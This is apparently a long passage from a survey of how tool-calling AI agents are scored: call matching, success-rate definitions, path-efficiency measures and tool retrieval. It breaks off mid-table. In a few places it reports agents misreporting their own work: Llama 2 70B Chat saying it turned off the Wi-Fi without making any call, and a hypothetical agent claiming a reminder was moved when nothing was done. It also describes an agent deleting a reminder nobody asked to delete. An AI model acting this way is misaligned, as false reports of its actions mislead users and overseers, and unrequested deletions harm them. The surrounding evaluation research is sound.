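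Mu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, measured how much difference this can make. They built 275 dialogues around 66 APIs for the kinds of tasks a voice assistant handles, and tested four models in two ways. In one test, the model received a finished conversation and only had to produce the call. In the other, a person following a script talked to the model, which had to ask for any missing details. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's argument values that were right with the share of expected values it supplied.

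| Model | History supplied | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93.9 | 76.8 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 90.8 | 90.1 |
| Code Llama 13B | 89.9 | 59.0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 29.4 | 19.4 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant swap places, which Mu and colleagues attribute to GPT-3.5's tendency to make the call before the user has given all the details. A supplied history already includes the question about those details and the user's answer. Llama 2 70B Chat sometimes generated a message saying that it had turned off the Wi-Fi when it had made no call.

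These models are old, and each dialogue leads to one final call, so the drop may be larger or smaller on API-Bank. But Mu and colleagues list API-Bank among the benchmarks with predefined histories, so the same mistake would stay hidden there.

With a supplied history, every model gets the same input at each step, and a wrong login can't also cause the next call to fail. This makes the scores useful for comparing models on single steps, but they don't give a good estimate of how many whole tasks an agent would complete.

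### Five calls at 90% accuracy

If a task needs $n$ calls, each correct with probability $p$ regardless of the others, the chance that all are correct is $p^n$. For five calls at 90% accuracy,

$$0.9^5 = 0.59049$$

so the agent gets all five right in about 59% of tasks.

Real errors are rarely independent. If each task has five calls and the agent gets 90% of all calls right, anywhere from 50% to 90% of tasks could have no errors. The figure is 90% if the agent gets every call wrong in a tenth of the tasks and makes no mistakes in the rest, and 50% if it makes exactly one mistake in half of the tasks. When the benchmark supplies the history, the agent's accuracy after one of its own errors is also uncertain and could be much lower. But an agent that notices an error message and tries again can complete a task despite a wrong call.

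On NESTful, a benchmark in which later calls use the results of earlier ones, scores for parts of a call can be much higher than scores for the whole sequence. Popescu and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 0.979 for function names and 0.774 for arguments, but matched the full reference sequence in only 24.6% of tasks. Its score based on executing the calls was higher, at 34.5%. So in at least about a tenth of the tasks, the calls passed when executed but didn't match the reference sequence. NESTful's name for this execution score is "win rate", but the score involves no opponent and is unrelated to ToolBench's win rate.

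### Calls, tools, answers and states

In the formulas below, $[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its calls or tasks.

The best-known benchmark for matching calls is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, compare syntax trees: a program breaks each call down into its function name and arguments, so that spacing or the order of named arguments doesn't matter. According to *APIGen* (2024), the program checks the function name, the required arguments and their data types. *ChatGLM* (2024) adds that it compares the call with a set of possible answers. Let $f$ be the function the agent called, $f^*$ the expected function, $a_k$ the value of argument $k$ and $V_k$ the values the benchmark accepts for it. In simplified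 form, the check on a call is

$$m = [f = f^*] \prod_k [a_k \in V_k]$$

and call accuracy is the average of $m$. The evaluator doesn't have to run the call. But if "NYC" isn't on the list of accepted values for a city, a call with "NYC" fails even where the real service would accept it. So does a call to a different function that does the same job. A correct call also doesn't show that the agent went on to read the result properly.

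A looser test asks only whether the agent used all the tools that the benchmark lists for a task. If $T$ is the set of tools the agent called and $T^*$ the set of required ones, the task passes when

$$[T^* \subseteq T] = 1$$

In this basic form, the test doesn't check the arguments, so an agent can book a hotel in the wrong city and pass. It also doesn't penalize extra calls, even harmful ones. An agent that finds a shorter route with a different tool fails.

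Matching the final answer avoids the problem of equivalent routes. With $y$ for the agent's answer, $y^*$ for the reference and $\equiv$ for "the evaluator treats them as equivalent", the test is

$$[y \equiv y^*]$$

A test of the final answer gives full credit for a lucky guess or an answer from memory, such as a sum done without the calculator, although neither shows that the agent can use a tool. The test also misses anything the agent did along the way, such as deleting a file. It works only if the correct answer stays the same, which rules out many questions about news, prices or weather unless the benchmark freezes the data.

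For tasks that change something, the evaluator can compare the final state $s$ of a database or file system with the state $s^*$ that a correct solution would produce:

$$[s = s^*]$$

The tau-bench family of benchmarks checks the final state of the database for agents that serve a simulated customer, for example of an airline or a shop. The third version of BFCL added a similar check for tasks with several turns, which runs at the end of each turn, according to the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope. Any sequence of calls that leads to the right state passes. Comparing the whole database also catches harmful extra changes, which a check of only the record the user asked about would miss. Neither check detects effects outside the database, such as an email to the wrong person. If a question requires no changes, an agent that does nothing leaves the correct state.

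### One request with four different verdicts

Suppose a user has two reminders for today, "call the bank" at 2 pm and "buy milk" at 5 pm. The user writes: "Move my bank reminder to 3 pm. How many reminders do I have today?" The reference solution lists the reminders, modifies the bank reminder and answers "two". In this example, the agent's calls match the reference only if it made the two expected calls and no others. The state check compares the text and time of every reminder.

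| What the agent did | Calls match | Required tools used | Answer matches | State matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the reminders, deleted the bank reminder, added it again at 3 pm, answered "two" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Listed the reminders, modified the right one, answered "three" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listed the reminders, modified the right one, also deleted "buy milk", answered "two" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
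| Made no calls, said the reminder was moved, guessed "two" | No | No | Yes | No |

Only the agent that deleted and re-added the reminder did everything the user asked, yet it fails both tests that check calls and tools. The agent that deleted "buy milk" gave an answer that matches the reference, but the deletion had made that answer false. If the evaluator ignored extra calls, this agent would pass on calls as well.

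Requiring both the right state and the right answer gives the sensible result here, since only the agent that re-added the reminder passes. The original tau-bench does roughly this by checking both the state of the database and whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed.

Such disagreements also occur in published results. *GOAT* introduces its own benchmark and reports both a call score and a success rate. The call score, invocation accuracy, is the number of calls that match the reference in name and arguments, divided by the number of distinct calls that the model made or the reference contains. On requests that span several tools, a Llama 3 8B model trained with the paper's method scored 26.5% on calls and GPT-4.1 scored 10.9%, but the Llama model's success rate was 12.3% and GPT-4.1's was 27.4%. The same automated pipeline produced the training data and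 the first draft of the benchmark, so the Llama model may have learned which calls the reference is likely to contain. GPT-4.1 also judged success, which may have raised its own score.

### What "success rate" means

RestBench, a benchmark with 100 requests for a film database and 57 for the music service Spotify, shows how "success rate" can change meaning. *RestGPT* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark with requests such as finding the director of today's most trending film. Because the answers change from day to day, the team recorded none and had people judge whether each result met the request. The success rate was the share of results that did.

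The team also reported the correct path rate, the share of attempts that contained the annotated sequence of calls. On the 100 film requests, 79% of their own agent's attempts contained the sequence but only 75% succeeded, so at least four contained it and still failed the user. On the Spotify requests, a ReAct agent succeeded in 54.5% of attempts but only 49.1% contained the sequence, so at least about three requests succeeded without it.

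Shi, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Learning in the Wild*, cite that work for their success rate but define the rate as the share of tasks in which the agent correctly called all the required tools. Their agent, AutoTools, scored 89% on the film requests, compared with 65% for Song and colleagues' agent under the same definition. The 89% does not show that AutoTools satisfied more users than the older agent did with its 75%, because no person judged AutoTools' results for the success rate.

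Even that definition may not describe what Shi and colleagues computed. If AutoTools called every required tool in 89% of tasks, then it called at least 89% of the required tools per task on average, but they report 84.7%. Counting the required tools of all tasks together, instead of averaging per task, could produce a figure that low only if nearly all the failed tasks were long ones in which the agent called almost none of the required tools.

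| Where the term appears | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, RestBench | A person judges that the result meets the request |
| Shi and colleagues, RestBench | The agent correctly called all the required tools |
| *GOAT*, RestBench | A person judges that the result meets the request |
| *GOAT*, its own benchmark | GPT-4.1 judges that the final answer solves the request |
| Xu and colleagues' ToolBench, most tasks | Running the agent's calls gives the right outcome |

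*GOAT* also applied the human-judged version to API-Bank's Plan+Retrieve+Call group, on the grounds that API-Bank's own scores don't directly measure whether a task succeeded. Its Llama-7B model had a success rate of 38.0% and a call accuracy of 42.2% on these tasks.

### The case for exact matching

Despite these weaknesses, matching calls against a reference is inexpensive and repeatable. A program can compare syntax trees for thousands of functions without access to the services behind them. *Notation Matters* (2026), which compares formats for describing tools to a model, calls BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks because a fixed program scores it, avoiding the cost and variation of a judge model. The study left out the BFCL tasks that rely on live public APIs because the APIs' responses change over time.

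Matching calls also shows where an agent went wrong. Li and colleagues used their call scores to sort errors by type. Alpaca's most common error was making no call at all (37% of its errors). For Lynx, the model produced by training Alpaca on API-Bank's data, it was calling an API with a different name from the annotated one (61%). These errors need different fixes, but a success rate would count both only as failures.

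Li and colleagues count every mismatch in API names as "API hallucination", so a call to a real API that would have served the user equally well could end up in the same category as a call to an invented one. GPT-4 lost points for making several calls at once, which the prompt didn't allow, whereas BFCL has whole categories of tasks that require it.

The simplest matching tasks no longer separate the best models. *CaveAgent* (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, as close to the maximum on BFCL's single-turn tasks. Patil and colleagues likewise found that leading models excelled at single-turn calls but still had difficulty with memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances, and long tasks. *CaveAgent* used four categories that BFCL normally scores by syntax tree, but it ran the generated code and compared the results instead, so a "BFCL score"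 can refer to more than one kind of match.

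## Path length and path efficiency

One agent may complete a task in four calls while another needs forty. Calls take time and often cost money, so some benchmarks also report path length, the number of calls or steps in an attempt. Others report path efficiency, which compares path length with a reference amount of work. Changing either the reference or the set of attempts averaged can reverse a ranking.

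### Six measures of one attempt

RestBench, the film and music benchmark from Song and colleagues, includes a request for a Spotify playlist of three Mariah Carey songs. The reference trajectory has four calls: search for the songs, look up the user's ID, create the playlist and add the songs. An agent might instead search, repeat the same search, look up the ID, fetch a list of music genres, create the playlist and add the songs. It would then have made six calls, two of them useless.

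In the table, $L$ is the number of calls the agent made, $L^*$ is the number in the reference trajectory, and $U$ is the number that contributed to the result. $S$ is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't.

| Measure | Formula | This attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Call count | $L$ | 6 |
| Excess calls | $L - L^*$ | 2 |
| Length ratio | $L^* / \max(L, L^*)$ | 0.67 |
| Success weighted by path length | $S \cdot L^* / \max(L, L^*)$ | 0.67 |
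| Redundancy | $1 - U/L$ | 0.33 |
| Correct path | 1 if the agent's calls include the reference calls in order, otherwise 0 | 1 |

If the agent had made the same six calls but added the wrong songs, the success-weighted score would drop to 0, but the call count, the excess and the length ratio would stay the same.

Even a simple count of calls depends on which calls are included, so two papers can report different path lengths for identical behaviour. In API-Bank tasks that require a search before each call, counting the searches doubles the length of a perfect path. Counting ToolBench's "finish" call adds one call to every attempt. Researchers must also decide whether to count failed calls.

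An unnecessary call lowers the length ratio more on short tasks than on long ones. One such call adds 1 to the excess-call count on any task, but it lowers the ratio to 0.67 on a two-call task and only to 0.91 on a ten-call task. This matters on RestBench, where the reference trajectories for the film requests average 2.3 calls.

### Correct path rate

The correct path rate, as Song and colleagues defined it, is the share of attempts that contain the reference calls in the same order, with any number of other calls in between. It therefore doesn't measure efficiency. An agent could make fifty pointless calls around the four needed for the playlist and still have a correct path.

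The order of calls counts, sometimes too strictly. Looking up the user's ID doesn't depend on the song search, so an agent could do it first. That agent would produce the same playlist in four calls, but its path would be scored as wrong because the reference path puts the search first.

Shi and colleagues later used the same name on the same benchmark for something looser. Their correct path rate is the share of the labelled tools that appear among the agent's calls. If $T$ is the set of tools the agent called and $T^*$ is the set of labelled tools, the two versions for a single task are

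$$\text{original} = [\,a^* \text{ appears in order within } a\,], \qquad \text{later} = \frac{|T \cap T^*|}{|T^*|}$$

where $a$ and $a^*$ are the agent's calls and the reference calls. The later version ignores order, and an agent that uses three of four labelled tools gets 0.75 instead of 0. Neither version penalises extra calls.

Shi and colleagues also report precision, which, unlike path rate, falls when an agent calls tools outside the labelled set. On the Spotify requests, ToolLLM (their name for the tree-search method DFSDT, run here with GPT-3.5 Turbo) had a path rate of 82.8%, higher than the 78.5% of their own agent, AutoTools. But its precision was only 25.3%, against 91.5% for AutoTools. They explain that the tree search kept calling incorrect tools instead of stopping.

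### Success weighted by path length

Many efficiency scores for tool use resemble a measure from robot navigation. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended it as the main score for robots that have to find their way to a place or an object. Over $N$ tasks,

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{L_i^*}{\max(L_i, L_i^*)}$$

where the lengths are distances, and $L_i^*$ is the shortest route from the start to the goal. A failed attempt scores 0, and a success scores 1 if the robot took the shortest route. A robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, the same as one that takes the perfect route but arrives only half the time.

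That equivalence is hard to defend for tool use. Suppose agent A completes 8 of 10 tasks with twice the reference number of calls, and agent B completes 5 of 10 with the reference number.

| | Tasks completed | Length ratio when successful | Success weighted by path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Agent B | 5 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 |

B ranks first although it leaves three more users without a result than A does. A would have to shorten its paths to 1.6 times the reference length to tie.

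Putting prices on the example shows how harshly the score penalizes extra calls. Suppose each reference trajectory has five calls, a failed attempt takes ten, a completed task is worth $1 and a call costs one cent. A makes 100 calls and nets $7.00, while B makes 75 calls and nets $4.25. B does better only if a call costs more than 12 cents, and at that price both agents lose money. Ranking B higher would make sense if extra calls did real harm, for example by locking accounts or sending messages to customers, but then a benchmark should measure that harm directly.

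The reference length $L^*$ is also a less reliable minimum for tool use than for robot navigation. A program can compute the shortest route through a known building, but for tool use $L^*$ is usually the length of a solution somebody wrote, and an agent may find a shorter one. The formula caps the ratio at 1, so a shorter solution scores no higher than one of length $L^*$.

Robotics researchers have found other problems that also apply to tool-use benchmarks. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that the same detour lowers the score more on a short route than on a long one, so scores aren't comparable between datasets whose shortest routes differ greatly in length. The same would apply to a comparison between RestBench and a benchmark with twenty-call tasks. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest route isn't always the fastest, and that a robot can pause or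 turn on the spot without lowering its score. A tool-using agent can likewise wait for a slow service or generate pages of reasoning without adding a call.

### Which attempts go into the average

Song and colleagues report the average number of excess calls over successful attempts only:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i:\,S_i=1}\left(L_i - L_i^*\right)$$

where $N_s$ is the number of successes. Leaving out failures seems reasonable, since the length of a path that leads nowhere has little meaning. But it favours agents that succeed only on easy tasks. Suppose one agent completes five easy tasks with no extra calls and fails five hard ones. Another does equally well on the easy tasks and also completes the hard ones, with three extra calls each. The average excess is 0 for the weaker agent and 1.5 for the stronger one.

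Their own results may contain an example. When they removed the component that extracts information from the services' replies, their agent's success rate on the Spotify requests fell from 72.7% to 47.3%, but its average excess was 0.24 calls, slightly lower than the full agent's 0.25. Success rates fell for all methods as the reference trajectories got longer, so the weakened agent's successes may have included a larger share of short tasks, which have fewer steps at which to make an extra call. Its lower excess is therefore probably not a sign of better planning.

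Including failures can create the opposite bias, because an agent that gives up early has a short path. An agent that gives up after one call on half of its tasks and makes six calls on the rest averages 3.5 calls, while one that makes six calls on every task averages 6.

Quick failures are not typical in recent results, however. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on TAE-Bench, a benchmark of 191 tasks with documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. For every model, failed runs averaged more calls than successful ones. Failures can therefore make a weaker model look less efficient than it is on the tasks it can do.

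TAE-Bench has 148 routine tasks, such as applying an expenses policy to receipts, and 43 strategy tasks, such as working out which holiday calendar a spreadsheet of working hours is based on. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the strategy tasks, but GPT-6 Astra averaged 26.2 calls per task and Kimi-K3.1-Pro averaged 62.4. The difference is large, but each average includes the 15 tasks that the model failed, and the two models may not have solved the same 28. Gemini-4-Argon had the lowest average on the strategy tasks, 21.2 calls, but solved only 17 of them.

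A better comparison uses only tasks that both models solved. The figures in *Beyond Task Success* imply that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 21.5 calls over all 191 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 17.3. On the 91 tasks that these two models and Claude Haiku 5.5 all solved, Opus averaged 14.5 calls and Sonnet 13.8, so most of Sonnet's apparent advantage disappears. Opus also solved about 39 more tasks than Sonnet overall.

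However, this method discards the tasks on which the models differ most. Of those 91 tasks, 83 were routine. It also works poorly for large groups of models. Only 18 of the 191 tasks were solved by all 27 models, so Liu and colleagues compare models in pairs or small groups, each with its own set of tasks.

### Search effort and abandoned branches

An agent can often raise its success rate by making more calls. Qin and colleagues measured this by comparing tree search (DFSDT) with ReAct's single sequence of steps. Tree search costs more, so they also ran ReAct repeatedly until its total cost matched DFSDT's, and counted a pass once any run found a valid solution. The table gives ChatGPT's pass rates.

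| Requests | ReAct, one run | ReAct, repeated to the same cost as DFSDT | DFSDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 37.8% | 49.4% | 58.0% |
| I2 | 40.6% | 49.4% | 70.6% |
| I3 | 27.6% | 34.6% | 62.8% |
| Average | 35.3% | 44.5% | 63.8% |

Repeating ReAct added 9.2 points on average. DFSDT, which backs up instead of starting over, added another 19.3 for about the same money.

Part of the gain may come from ToolBench's pass rules, since a tree search is more likely to try all the APIs and so pass even if it gives up. But Guo and colleagues also found a large gain from tree search on tasks selected in advance as solvable, so the extra searching does seem to produce real solutions.

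The length of the final path can hide the calls an agent made on branches it abandoned. Suppose an agent tries a flight API four times with different arguments, backs up, makes three calls to a second API, backs up again, and then finds the answer with two calls to a third. The branch that leads to the answer has two calls, but the agent made nine. If a paper reported the length of the successful branch, this agent would look faster than a ReAct agent that found the answer in three calls.

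Even a count of every tool call leaves out the model's other work. In a standard depth-first search, the model would rank the possible next steps, which takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons for $n$ options. Qin and colleagues dropped the ranking to save money, after finding that the option generated first usually ranked highest. A method that kept the ranking would cost much more but make no additional tool calls.

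Similar trade-offs appear on RestBench. Shi and colleagues let a ReAct agent run up to three times, stopping once it completed the task. On the Spotify requests, the share of tasks in which it correctly called all the required tools rose from 50.9% to 59.7%, but its precision fell from 44.8% to 30.5%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of a call and whether a wrong call can do damage.

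### Why ToolBench's win rate doesn't reward short paths

Two of the six criteria for ToolBench's win rate concern the API calls an attempt makes. Under "exploration", the attempt that tried more potentially useful APIs is better. Under "cost", the attempt with fewer repeated calls is better, but only if both attempts used the same number of APIs.

Suppose two agents give the same correct weather forecast, but one calls a single weather API and the other calls three to see whether they agree. The second agent wins on these criteria because it explored more, and the cost criterion is never applied. A high win rate therefore doesn't show that an agent is economical, and may mean that it isn't.

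Qin and colleagues had reason to be cautious about rewarding short paths, because human experts in their early tests often disagreed about which of two paths was better. One expert might prefer an agent that answered after a few calls, while another might prefer one that checked the information against every available API.

### Deciding which calls were unnecessary

A call count doesn't distinguish useful calls from useless ones. Some newer benchmarks are designed to label individual calls, using a reference trajectory, a judge model or a list of facts that the agent has to find.

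*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) takes the simplest approach. It has 5,670 requests built around 1,228 tools, and it gives each request a reference trajectory, usually with three to ten tools. The exact match score requires the agent to use the reference tools and no others. The inclusion score is the share of reference tools that the agent used, so extra tools don't affect it. The team removed most duplicate tools, which makes exact match fairer here than it would be on ToolBench, whose tools overlap.

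The benchmark does not score path length, and the gap between its inclusion and exact-match scores does not measure waste. On indirectly worded requests, Claude 3.7 scored 0.554 on inclusion but only 0.135 on exact match, mainly because it missed tools it needed. He and colleagues did find redundant calls when they read failed attempts. When asked about the airport in Zurich, one model also fetched the codes of all airports, which was related but didn't help. Other models called railway tools for a question about flights. The team suspects that the first model was too cautious and that the others understood the request poorly.

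Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, avoid reference trajectories altogether. Their method, TRACE, stores each call with its arguments and result as a piece of evidence. If the final answer is correct, a judge model picks the smallest set of evidence needed to reach that answer, and the score is

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{pieces of evidence needed}}{\text{pieces of evidence collected}}$$

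An agent that makes five calls scores 0.6 if its answer depends on only three of them. The score doesn't account for shorter routes the agent could have taken. An agent that reads six pages one by one scores 1 if its answer draws on all six, even if a single search would have found the answer.

To test the judge, the team added unnecessary steps to efficient trajectories and checked whether the judge could find them. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 94.6% of the steps correctly with the stored evidence and 86.1% when it judged the whole trajectory without that evidence. On a second dataset, the stored evidence made almost no difference for the same model. Steps that researchers insert may also be easier to spot than the detours agents take on their own.

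Efficiency scores for real agents depended heavily on the judge. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.88 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 0.71 with o3-mini. That difference of 0.17 is larger than the 0.12 gap between Llama 3.3 70B (0.78) and Qwen-7B (0.90) when all four judges are averaged. Kim and colleagues use those two models to show that efficiency can distinguish agents with similar accuracy. The ranking is plausible because all four judges put Qwen-7B ahead, one of them by only about 0.01, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

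TAE-Bench replaces the judge with a program and an evidence graph prepared in advance for each task. Three experts solved each task independently, and the team built the graph from their solutions. Each node is a fact, an intermediate result or a required state, and links show which nodes support which others. For an expense claim, the nodes might be the amount in the spreadsheet, the total on the receipt, the rule in the policy and the final decision. The 191 graphs have 11,846 nodes in total, each with an automatic check that detects when a call has produced that node's evidence.

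The program then gives each call one of four labels:

- **Effective:** the call produced new evidence, or prepared the way for a call that did, for example by writing a script that the agent later ran.
- **Redundant:** the call worked but added nothing that the graph recognises.
- **Repeat:** the agent had already made the same call successfully.
- **Error:** the call failed.

The effective interaction rate is the share of calls with the first label, averaged over the tasks that the model solved:

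$$\text{EIR} = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i:\,S_i=1}\frac{U_i}{L_i}$$

In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both solve the task. Two of Sol's three steps produce new evidence (67%), compared with two of DeepSeek's fifteen (13%). The agent can earn full credit with any order of calls, and it can read a receipt with text recognition or look at the photo directly.

A model can have a high effective rate and still take a long path or fail many tasks. An agent that splits its work into twenty small calls can score 100% if each call adds something. On the 127 tasks that both Kimi-K3.1-Pro and its predecessor Kimi-K3 solved, the newer model made fewer calls (27.0 against 29.7) but had a slightly lower effective rate. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest effective rate on the strategy tasks, 60.6%, but solved only 22 of 43. The rate covers only solved tasks, so the 21 that Sol failed don't affect it.

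Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs have limits. Three experts won't think of every sensible way to explore a task, so a useful call can go without credit. A match shows that a fact appeared in a tool's output, but not that the agent understood or used it. The team would accept a program that misses up to 10% of useful calls, and describes a procedure for comparing the labels with those of human reviewers, but reports no results from that procedure. The leaderboard uses one run per model and task, so it doesn't measure chance differences between runs.

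### What people consider wasted effort

Another approach is to ask people which of two successful attempts was more efficient. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that book taxi rides in Chinese. The benchmark has 58 tasks, 26 tools and a language model that plays the customer. People first did each task in the role of the agent, and the median number of tool calls and messages they needed became the reference, or floor.

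The score penalises only what lies above that floor. If $e_{\text{tool}}$ is the number of excess tool calls and $e_{\text{turn}}$ is the number of excess messages to the customer, then

$$\text{efficiency utility} = S \times 0.884^{\,e_{\text{tool}}} \times 0.783^{\,e_{\text{turn}}}$$

The team fitted the two penalties to people's choices between pairs of successful attempts. On a logarithmic scale, an extra message lowers the score about twice as much as an extra call. The larger penalty for messages makes sense for a taxi customer, who has to answer each question but never sees the calls. In one successful attempt, an agent needed 25 calls to book a ride to a McDonald's, 18 more than the floor, because it guessed at several locations before using the destination the customer had given. With no excess messages, that attempt would score 0.11.

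On new tasks, the score agreed with people's choices in 78.7% of pairs. When the attempts in a pair differed in the number of messages, agreement was 90.6%. When they differed only in the number of tool calls, agreement was 50%, no better than chance. People preferred the attempt with fewer calls in 11 of those 22 pairs and the one with more calls in the other 11.

A further test suggests that this result didn't come from people choosing at random. When a second person judged nearly the same set of pairs, the two people agreed 78.3% of the time. They apparently saw a difference in quality that the number of calls didn't capture. The sample is small and most of the labels came from one person, but the result is a serious problem for any score that treats every extra call as waste.

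Across all 24 models, those that completed more tasks tended to have higher efficiency scores, partly because failures score 0. Among the 12 most efficient models, there was no clear relationship between success and efficiency. The model with the highest success rate, 87.4%, ranked tenth on efficiency, mainly because it made extra tool calls. Because the score did poorly on pairs that differed only in tool calls, that ranking may be weak evidence of how customers would have felt.

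Han and colleagues caution that their penalties may reflect local expectations of service. They also left out models with hidden reasoning. Neither count would include that reasoning.

### When a longer path is better

There is some evidence that better agents take shorter paths. Liu and colleagues compared 22 pairs of models from the same company whose accuracy differed by at least five points. In 19 of the pairs, the more accurate model made fewer calls on the tasks that both solved. Kim and colleagues found that models that used more turns tended to be less accurate, and suggested that a long history makes it harder to reason well. The reverse is also possible, since an agent that has misunderstood a task will often need more calls.

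Neither result shows that cutting calls would make an agent better, because some extra calls are checks. A taxi agent that looks up the travel time to several pickup points makes more calls than one that guesses, but is more likely to choose a point that suits the customer. In a TAE-Bench spreadsheet task, Qwen3.8-Max printed a report of an empty formula cell and then handed in the file unchanged. Qwen4-Max found the gaps in its draft, repaired them and then checked every period again, a step that a penalty on calls would discourage.

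The newer scores don't fully solve this problem. On TAE-Bench, an agent earns no new credit for finding the same fact again with a different tool. If it reads a total with text recognition and then looks at the photo to confirm the total, the second call gets a "redundant" label. TRACE has a similar weakness, because the smallest set of evidence for a correct answer will usually leave out a check that only confirmed it. Both scores are calculated after the answer has turned out to be right, which the agent didn't know when it decided to check.

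Additional checks are not always useful. In another TAE-Bench task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro measured values in a chart pixel by pixel and kept refining them after it had everything it needed. GPT-6.1 Terra read the values from two enlarged images and was also correct. Telling useful checks from unnecessary ones requires knowing how likely an error was and how serious it would have been, and none of these scores includes either.

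### Calls, rounds and tokens

Calls also differ in how much work they do, since one script can replace many calls. In a TAE-Bench example, GPT-6 Astra encoded a problem, solved it and saved the result in a single Python call, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro used eight calls for the same work and some extra checks. Both got the right answer. AutoTools, the agent from Shi and colleagues, is designed to write programs that call several tools at once. On a test set whose tasks need 7.3 tool calls on average, its success rate stopped rising after about four rounds of interaction.

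Such an agent has a short path if the benchmark counts scripts, but a long one if it counts the tool calls inside them. AutoTools used fewer tokens per task than the methods it was compared with. But it first has to turn each tool's documentation into a function, which took another 2,703 tokens per tool on average with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The more often the agent uses a tool, the fewer tokens this step adds per use.

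Batching causes a similar problem. Many models can issue several calls in one round, before they see any of the results. Four models correctly completed a TAE-Bench audit of 32 receipts, with very different totals:

| Model | Calls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 73 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85 | 58 |

Sol combined the receipts into four large images, so it needed few calls. Terra read all 32 separately but issued those calls in two rounds. Sol is the most efficient by number of calls and Terra by number of rounds.

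The number of rounds matters more for token use than the number of calls. The model processes the whole conversation so far in every round, so a long history adds tokens each time. Liu and colleagues used each count to predict token use on tasks left out of the fit. For the median model, rounds explained about 94% of the variation and calls explained 79%. In the median fit, doubling the number of rounds roughly tripled the number of tokens.

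A model that makes fewer calls can therefore still cost more to run. On 158 tasks that both models solved, GPT-6 Astra averaged 15.2 calls and GPT-6.1 Terra 18.9, yet Astra used about 65,000 more tokens per task. Most of the extra tokens were earlier text that the system read back from a cache. Providers often charge less for cached text, so the difference in price may be smaller than the difference in tokens. Companies also count tokens differently, so these comparisons are more reliable within one model family than between families.

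Failed tasks can account for much of a model's token use. Kimi-K3 failed 31.4% of the TAE-Bench tasks but used 77.0% of its tokens on them, so an efficiency score based only on its successes would leave out most of the tokens it used.

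## Tools supplied in advance and tools the agent must find

An agent can call only the tools it knows about, and benchmarks differ in how it learns about them. In the supplied-tools setting, also called the oracle or ground-truth setting, the benchmark gives the agent the tools labelled as relevant to the task. In the open-retrieval setting, the agent or a search component has to find the tools in a large collection. Pass rates of 60% in both settings don't show that two agents are equally good, because only one had to cope with failed searches.

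### Settings between the two extremes

Many tests fall somewhere between these settings. Some use a retriever, a program that ranks tools by how closely their documentation matches the request.

| Tools the agent receives | Work involved beyond making the calls |
|---|---|
| Only the labelled tools | None |
| The labelled tools and some others | Choosing between tools |
| Every tool from one domain, such as travel | Choosing from a longer list that may contain similar tools |
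| The five tools a retriever ranks highest | Finding the tools (the retriever's job) and coping if one is missing |
| A search tool | Deciding what to search for and when to search again |
| The full collection | Choosing from hundreds or thousands of tools, if their descriptions fit in the prompt |

ToolBench's "ground truth" APIs are all the APIs that Qin and colleagues sampled before ChatGPT wrote the request. The agent receives the whole set, up to 15 for a request that spans several tools, although ChatGPT may have listed only a few of them as relevant. API-Bank supplies the tools in most of its dialogues and a search tool in the rest.

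A test that shows a model only the tool it needs next can hide large differences between models. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested four models on 102 office tasks, such as moving a dentist appointment, with simulated tools. When all 100 tools were visible, Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task and Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48%. When a filter showed only the tool needed next, Haiku completed 94%.

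The filter did part of the agent's work by using a list of what each tool needs and produces to find the shortest sequence of calls, then revealing that sequence one tool at a time. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its experiments, where the supplied tool list came from a reference solution and so revealed the plan. It treats the resulting score as an upper bound on what an agent could achieve.

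### Finding a tool and choosing it

If $F$ means that the needed tools reached the agent, the chance of solving a task is

$$P(\text{solved}) = P(F)\,P(\text{solved} \mid F) + P(\text{not } F)\,P(\text{solved} \mid \text{not } F)$$

When the tools are supplied, $P(F)$ is 1 if the labels are right, so the score measures only $P(\text{solved} \mid F)$. When the agent must retrieve them, the score depends on both $P(F)$ and $P(\text{solved} \mid F)$. An agent can still solve a task without the labelled tools, for example by using a substitute or answering from memory.

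Showing a model more tools makes the right one more likely to be included but harder to pick. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* They pooled 370 functions from BFCL, the function-calling leaderboard, and ranked them by keyword match for each of 120 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to choose exactly one function from the top of the ranking. In the middle row of the table, a small trained program decided how many functions to show for each request.

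| Functions shown | Right function shown | Chosen when shown | Chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
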